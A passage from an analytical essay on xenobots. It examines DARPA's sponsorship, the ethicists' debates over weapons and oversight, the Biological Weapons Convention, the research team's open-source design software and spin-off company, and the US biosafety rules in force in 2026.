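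Bongard did not discuss DARPA on Science Friday or in Seven Days, and neither did Kriegman on NPR, Blackiston in Dazed, or Levin and Bongard in Grow. None of the published questions was about DARPA, so this isn't evidence that anyone avoided the subject. But the researchers knew that people were uneasy, and they volunteered answers about pandemics and escape but not about their sponsor. Even a short account of the machine-learning program would have informed CNN's readers better than the words "military use" did.

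Levin has since written at length about the ethics of his work in the Levin Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In the version online in August 2026, he argues that factory farming deserves far more outrage than living machines made of skin cells. He writes that he loses sleep over the risk of failing to turn these discoveries into treatments for people who are suffering. He grants that what could go wrong is "something to keep an eye on", but his answers on ethics do not mention weapons or DARPA.

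## The argument over weapons and oversight among ethicists, 2020 to 2026

In January 2020, the week the first xenobot paper appeared, Simon Coghlan and Kobi Leins of the University of Melbourne warned in The Conversation that people could hijack life functions for bad ends. They published two more articles on xenobots by the end of 2021. Leins has also written a book on how international law limits the use of nanomaterials as weapons.

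### The case made by Coghlan and Leins

In their first article, Coghlan and Leins compared xenobots with nuclear physics, chemistry and AI, fields in which people have put discoveries to unintended or malicious uses. They asked who should decide who gets access to xenobots, whether xenobots need built-in kill switches, and whether there should be a moratorium until regulators have rules, in case people learn to make xenobots at home. They left these questions open and credited the xenobot researchers with recognising that the ethics needed discussion.

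Coghlan and Leins were more explicit about weapons in *Living Robots* (2020), a letter in the American Journal of Bioethics. They warned that future "biobots", a broader term that includes constructs made from the cells of other animals, might be adapted "for use in warfare and assassinations". As evidence, they cited earlier scientific advances that had led to chemical and biological weapons, even where treaties forbade them. They admitted that advanced biobots were speculative but thought it ethically important to plan for them.

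The history shows that states sometimes break treaties, but not that a biobot would make a good weapon, and the same argument applies to most new biotechnology. The letter makes a better case for writing rules early, because they are easier to write before companies and laboratories depend on a technology.

Coghlan and Leins returned to the subject in December 2021, after the replication result. They cited the philosopher Francis Bacon's idea that some research is too dangerous to do, and said they did not believe this of current xenobots, though it might be true of later ones. They pointed to a 2017 report by the US national academies as a model for regulation. The report would allow heritable editing of human genes only for compelling medical purposes and under strict oversight, but they noted that organisms able to perpetuate themselves were far beyond its scope.

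None of the three articles mentions DARPA or any other funder. Their argument is about what later biobots could do, whoever pays for them, so it isn't evidence of what the US military wanted. Coghlan and Leins still missed something by leaving out the sponsor, because whoever funds the next version has a say in what it does.

### What the Biological Weapons Convention covers

In their 2021 article, Coghlan and Leins wrote that international law already bans any hostile use of xenobots. They cited the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which prohibits the use of chemical and biological weapons in war.

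Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bars member states from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological agents or toxins of types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, even if they never use them. It also bars them from having equipment or means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. Because the ban depends on purpose, a cluster of frog cells built to study movement is lawful. The convention does not define "biological agent", but its wording is broad, and a state that built xenobots to hurt people would struggle to argue that they fell outside it.

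Coghlan and Leins added that the law is less clear about uses outside warfare. This is right about careless release or hobby projects, but less so about deliberate attacks. Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires each member state to prohibit within its territory the same conduct the treaty forbids to states, and that includes building a biological weapon for a private murder.

The purpose test also leaves a lot of military research legal. The convention allows work for protective purposes, so an army could develop a living sensor for dangerous chemicals without violating the treaty. DARPA's support for xenobots is therefore compatible with the convention as far as outsiders can tell, but they can't tell much because the negotiators didn't include inspections.

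### The researchers' commentary of November 2020

In their 2020 commentary on the ethics of computer-designed organisms, Levin, Bongard and Lunshof were as worried about misuse as Coghlan and Leins. They wrote that "malevolent actors" could create new living machines, just as they could create new viruses or bacteria. They said oversight would reduce the risk, but malicious projects might be very hard to detect and would probably escape regulations written for scientists.

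They differed on how much weight to give the danger. They considered it far lower than the danger from viruses, bacteria and gene drives (genetic elements that spread through a population faster than ordinary inheritance allows), which are all already well suited to reproducing in the wild. They noted that the xenobots of 2020 were short-lived, hard to make in quantity and unable to reproduce, and concluded that vigorous research into the technology and its risks was a better response than stifling it.

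They took the ecological risks of later versions seriously, warning about food chains and calling for kill switches, as already described. They also warned that the evolutionary algorithm used in the design may find a body that scores well without doing what the user wanted. They recommended making small changes and monitoring them closely in a controlled setting. This is sensible advice for avoiding accidents, but someone with bad intentions would have no reason to follow it.

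The comparison with viruses, like Levin's "just nuts" remark to Sokol, concerns which dangers are greater now. One of the limits the authors listed changed within about a year, when the team announced self-replication.

The commentary does not discuss military use by a government. "Malevolent actors" suggests criminals or terrorists, and the regulations such people are expected to escape are rules for scientists. Yet the acknowledgements credit DARPA with supporting Levin, under the same cooperative agreement as the 2020 xenobot paper. DARPA's support evidently did not stop Levin from publishing a warning about misuse. But the commentary does not address how to judge a lawful military project, the question DARPA's involvement raises.

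### An ethicist inside the project

Lunshof is a philosopher at Harvard's Wyss Institute who also trained as a nurse. In an interview with Grow (2020), she said she had contacted Levin after learning about his work. She said scientists would come to her desk and ask whether something was acceptable, or "Am I crossing a line there?" People expect an ethicist to draw boundaries, she said, but she more often asked whether a new finding should change everyone's point of view, including her own.

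She did not think xenobots could be wronged, at least at that stage, but said that how people designed and used them, and for what purposes, might raise ethical questions. She also told Grow that giving xenobots the ability to reproduce would require "extensive multidisciplinary deliberation".

Sixteen months later, the team announced replicating xenobots. Seven Days reported that Lunshof had asked early on about biosafety and what might happen if the material left the laboratory. The team answered that collecting the cells did not harm the frogs, which regularly shed such cells into the environment. Whether the frogs are harmed has no bearing on biosafety, and the fact that they shed cells is more reassuring about loose cells than about clusters shaped to move and gather things. Seven Days did not report whether the wider deliberation had taken place.

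Lunshof told Seven Days that some social scientists accused her of "being in the wrong camp" and of giving the research her ethical seal of approval, and that some colleagues thought she was risking her reputation. She replied that her critics mistook ethics for a process of justification, in which she makes research legitimate by not condemning it. She also said that scientists and ethicists have to earn the public's trust.

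Lunshof's reply explains her intentions, but the critics were also concerned about how her presence looks from outside, and they had some grounds for this. In 2021 the University of Vermont reassured the public that "ethics experts" had vetted the xenobots, which readers could easily take as approval of the whole project. Lunshof also co-wrote the commentary that recommended vigorous research, so she was a participant as well as a critic. In her favour, the commentary's acknowledgements credit her support to the Greenwall Foundation, which funds bioethics, and not to DARPA. Working closely with the researchers also has an advantage, because ethicists who keep their distance tend to hear about an experiment only once it is finished.

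### What ethical review can find out about a sponsor

An embedded ethicist can ask her colleagues what they plan to build and why, read the award documents if they share them, and notice if a project shifts away from medicine. This access is useful under a cooperative agreement like DARPA's, because the scientists know what the agency has asked for. But she cannot see the agency's internal plans or know how it might later use published results. Neither of Lunshof's interviews mentions DARPA, so it is unclear whether she looked into the agency's aims.

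Seven Days reported that Lunshof could take anything she found unacceptable to the universities' institutional review boards, which it described as overseeing all research on living creatures. In the United States, however, institutional review boards oversee research on people, and an animal care and use committee approved the xenobot work at Tufts. In its *Request for Comment* (2026), the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, lists both of these bodies and biosafety committees as pillars of oversight.

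An animal committee reviews the treatment of frogs and embryos but not a defence agency's reasons for funding the research. The public could therefore learn nothing about military plans from even a perfect record of animal review.

### Clusters, software and knowledge

The frog-cell clusters, the software that designs them and the knowledge of how cells organise themselves raise different dual-use questions. Most of the researchers' answers about safety apply only to the clusters.

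Levin repeated those answers in *Biological Robots*, the team's essay by Blackiston and colleagues, published in a journal in August 2023. He added that xenobots are much easier to contain than engineered bacteria or viruses. In his part of the essay, Kriegman was more modest about what xenobots could do, writing that "they cannot solve any problems at all." He was correcting the hype, but his point is also a good safety argument, since a xenobot that cannot yet do a useful job is unlikely to be much use to an attacker.

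By the team's own account, the reassurance that xenobots have unmodified frog DNA is temporary. Levin wrote in the same essay that new ingredients such as engineered DNA "will certainly be added in the future", and Kriegman thought genetic changes might one day let xenobots sense their surroundings and learn.

A xenobot's short life does not limit the risk from the software, which anyone can copy and keep. In *Xenobots and computer-designed organisms*, an essay from about 2022 for GESDA, a Geneva science-diplomacy foundation, the team said it had made the design software open source. Its only answer to safety concerns about the software is on its website, where it draws a comparison with a talented biologist who has bad intentions. That comparison looks even weaker given the team's calculation, in the GESDA essay, that physically building every design its algorithm explored would have taken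 12 million years.

In *Harnessing A.I. hallucination* (Black, 2025), Bongard described the designs as "immune to human interpretation", and Black reported that the team does not fully know why the body plans work. Someone inspecting a design on a screen might therefore not recognise a dangerous one. However, the published simulations do not model disease or poison.

Building xenobots by hand has been another barrier, but the team told GESDA that it was working on automating the process. Automation would speed up useful experiments, but it would also remove the safeguard that xenobots are hard to make in quantity.

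Knowledge of how cells organise themselves can't be recalled or given a kill switch. The researchers defend their work by pointing to its benefits. Levin argued in 2023 that learning to guide cells could lead to treatments for birth defects, injuries and cancer, and that abandoning the research would have a massive opportunity cost. He may well be right, and that is a reason to accept some risk, but it doesn't show how large the risk is. The best evidence that the risk is small for now is that the published experiments are far from anything harmful. But the team told GESDA that the technology was "not likely to remain in the lab for long" and that people should start anticipating what comes next.

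The 2023 essay does not answer concerns about weapons or DARPA. It was mostly a response to biologists who disliked words such as "robot" and "organism". Kriegman called the carbon footprint of the computer simulations arguably the most pressing ethical concern of xenobot research. The concern is fair, but ranking it first is surprising given the 2020 commentary's warning about malicious use.

### The institute and the company

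Bongard and Levin later founded the Institute for Computationally Designed Organisms, which spans their laboratories in Vermont and Massachusetts. Its aims include regenerating limbs, removing toxins from the environment and inspecting machines on land and in water. The institute also promises to help address "vitally important ethical and philosophical questions". Its website does not name a funder and refers potential supporters to the Tufts office that deals with companies and foundations.

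They also co-founded a company, Fauna Systems, to find commercial uses for biobots. Two of its other co-founders, both directors, are investors. Randy Castleman manages a family's climate investments, and Eugene Durenard runs a Swiss holding company for life sciences. The company's website does not list its funders or mention any military money. This is weak evidence either way, since young companies often keep their funding private.

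Fauna Systems lists among its technical claims that biobots can't infect other animals or plants and can't "reproduce without bounds". But it also describes, as a special case, biobots that assemble similar ones from cells in their environment, and says engineered genetic circuits can extend biobots' natural senses. The safety claims fit the xenobots of 2021, but each new product would need its own evidence.

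The team told GESDA that an early application would probably be biosensors for dangers such as pathogens or gas leaks. Such sensors have obvious value to armed forces as well as civilians. Kriegman gave a reason to treat these forecasts carefully when he wrote in the 2023 essay that describing a compelling purpose helps in talking to journalists and funding agencies, and that biological robots may never become a viable technology.

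### US rules in 2026

The main federal rule on dangerous biology is the United States Government's *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which the White House science office approved on 20 July. It bans federal funding for research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and could seriously harm society. It replaces the 2024 policy on dual-use research. CITI Program, which teaches researchers the rules for their work, describes the main change as a move from listing pathogens to judging consequences.

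This broad test could in principle cover xenobots, but current ones almost certainly fall outside the ban. US criminal law defines a "biological agent" as a microorganism, an infectious substance or a component of either that can cause death, disease or damage, and a ball of frog skin is none of these. Most of the seven outcomes concern infection, immunity or treatment. The one closest to xenobot research is an increase in an agent's stability or ability to spread, since the team has tried to make xenobots replicate for longer. Even then, the research would have to threaten significant harm to society, which is hard to imagine with current xenobots.

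The policy still places weaker requirements on xenobot laboratories. Universities that receive federal life-sciences money must check all their life-sciences research against the policy's definitions, and scientists applying for federal funds must state in writing whether their proposals meet them. Universities have until January 2027 to set up the required review bodies, according to CITI Program.

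United States Government policy mostly exempts design software. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even when the research produces designs for new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person that officials have listed as a concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to build a dangerous design. Scientists assessing their projects must consider informational risks as well as biological ones.

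The current NIH biosafety guidelines cover research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material (NIH, 2026). They do not cover xenobots made from untreated frog cells, which contain no such material. The 2020 walkers are a less clear case because the team had injected their cells with messenger RNA. In August 2026, NIH proposed a wider policy that would cover research with disease-causing microbes, toxins and genetically modified cells if it poses a known or potential risk to human health. The policy would still not cover untreated frog cells.

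If researchers add engineered genes, as Levin expects, the current guidelines would apply, and so would the draft if the work might endanger human health. Oversight would then increase, and the reassurance about ordinary frog DNA would no longer be true. But the draft covers only laboratory research, so it would not settle whether anyone may release xenobots into a river, the use of most concern in the 2020 commentary.

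The July policy binds every federal agency that funds life-sciences research, including DARPA. Companies that take no federal money are largely outside it, since the government only encourages privately funded institutions to adopt similar procedures and leaves stronger measures to a working group. An independent body has to review any DARPA project that might produce a dangerous agent, although the department can request a faster review for work critical to national security. The scientists would have to set out the expected benefits as well as the risks, which could reveal some of the agency's reasons for funding the work. But DARPA could fund a harmless xenobot for a military sensor without explaining its purpose to the review body, because the requirement applies only to potentially dangerous projects.
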